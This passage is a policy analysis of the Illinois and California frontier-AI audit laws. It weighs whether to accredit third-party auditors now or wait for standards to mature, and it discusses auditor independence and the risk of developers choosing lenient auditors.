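NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, opposed the Illinois audits in May 2026. It argued that frontier-model safety had no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, so the state was ordering companies to buy a service that didn't exist. It wanted the legislature to drop the audits, or first study whether qualified auditors could exist in time.

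Some of its objections don't apply to the final act. For example, it criticised the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which doesn't appear in the enacted definitions or in the section on frameworks and audits. Its point about auditors still applies. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on complying with the act, expects the pool of candidates to be small at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

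Registering auditors before standards exist could do harm. The California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature" and would promote audits of questionable quality, according to Citizen Portal. Clients who see a registration number may stop checking whether the auditor is competent, even though the auditor only had to fill in a form to get it.

An early scheme also risks fixing today's methods in place, and even a test as hard as AISI's Zero Energy network can quickly become too easy. If a government had approved evaluators in 2025 for their ability to run a particular set of hacking tasks, many of them might now hold approval for a test that no longer distinguishes between frontier models, and they would have a financial reason to defend it.

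Established firms would be well placed to shape and satisfy the rules. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. A large accountancy firm can afford staff to write procedures and follow consultations, while four researchers with a better way to test models may not be able to. The fee for California's register is unlikely to keep such small groups out, because it can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Requiring a long record of audits would be a bigger obstacle, since nobody has much of one in this field.

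Supporters of early accreditation can answer much of this. Some parts of a scheme don't depend on the state of the science. Whatever methods an auditor uses, she shouldn't check her own work, own shares in the client or lose her fee if she finds a problem. A scheme could set those rules now and revise its technical requirements every year, and SB 813 already requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. NetChoice's complaint that nobody certifies auditors is also as good a reason to start certifying them as to postpone the audits.

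Waiting for the auditing industry to mature also has risks. Firms have little reason to hire and train auditors for work that may never become compulsory, so the wait may be long. In 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed annual audits for frontier developers but delayed them until 2030 to give the new industry time to grow. SB 53, the law California eventually passed, doesn't require audits.

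### The case against letting developers choose

The argument for acting now is that developers will otherwise choose their own auditors. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman observes that neither state has a clear way to verify that companies follow them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a wider move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. An audit may not demonstrate much if the developer can hire anyone it considers competent.

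The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to financial audits and said businesses wouldn't work without audited accounts. Investors rely on accounts partly because an accountant who signs false ones can lose the right to practise. An auditor of a frontier developer in Illinois has no comparable licence to lose.

The small number of developers makes the problem worse. A penetration-testing firm with 200 clients can risk annoying one of them. If an auditor of frontier developers had five clients paying equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a fifth, and the other four would notice why it had lost the work.

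Sceptics' best reply is that accreditation wouldn't remove this pressure. A list of approved AI auditors would exclude the clearly unqualified, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it, as merchants can with approved card-industry scanning vendors. The federal draft has the same weakness, because developers would hire the licensed organisations themselves.

Sceptics can also argue that publishing audit reports constrains auditors in some of the ways a licence would. In Illinois, other researchers will be able to read the reports, and an auditor who approves a developer's controls shortly before a serious accident will struggle to win clients who want credible audits. This does constrain auditors, but slowly, because a lenient one could work for years without an accident exposing it. Redactions may also hide the relevant details.

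The case for waiting is much stronger for technical examinations than for rules on independence. One can reasonably doubt that anyone could write a fair five-year syllabus for evaluating frontier models today, but Illinois would seem to lose little by adopting California's ban on auditing one's own work.

Illinois developers will have to choose auditors before California's register is likely to help much. Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028. California must publish its criteria for IVOs by that month but need not open the register until a year later. A developer that hires an auditor in early 2028 may therefore have no official list to consult, and will have to decide for itself what "demonstrated competence" means.
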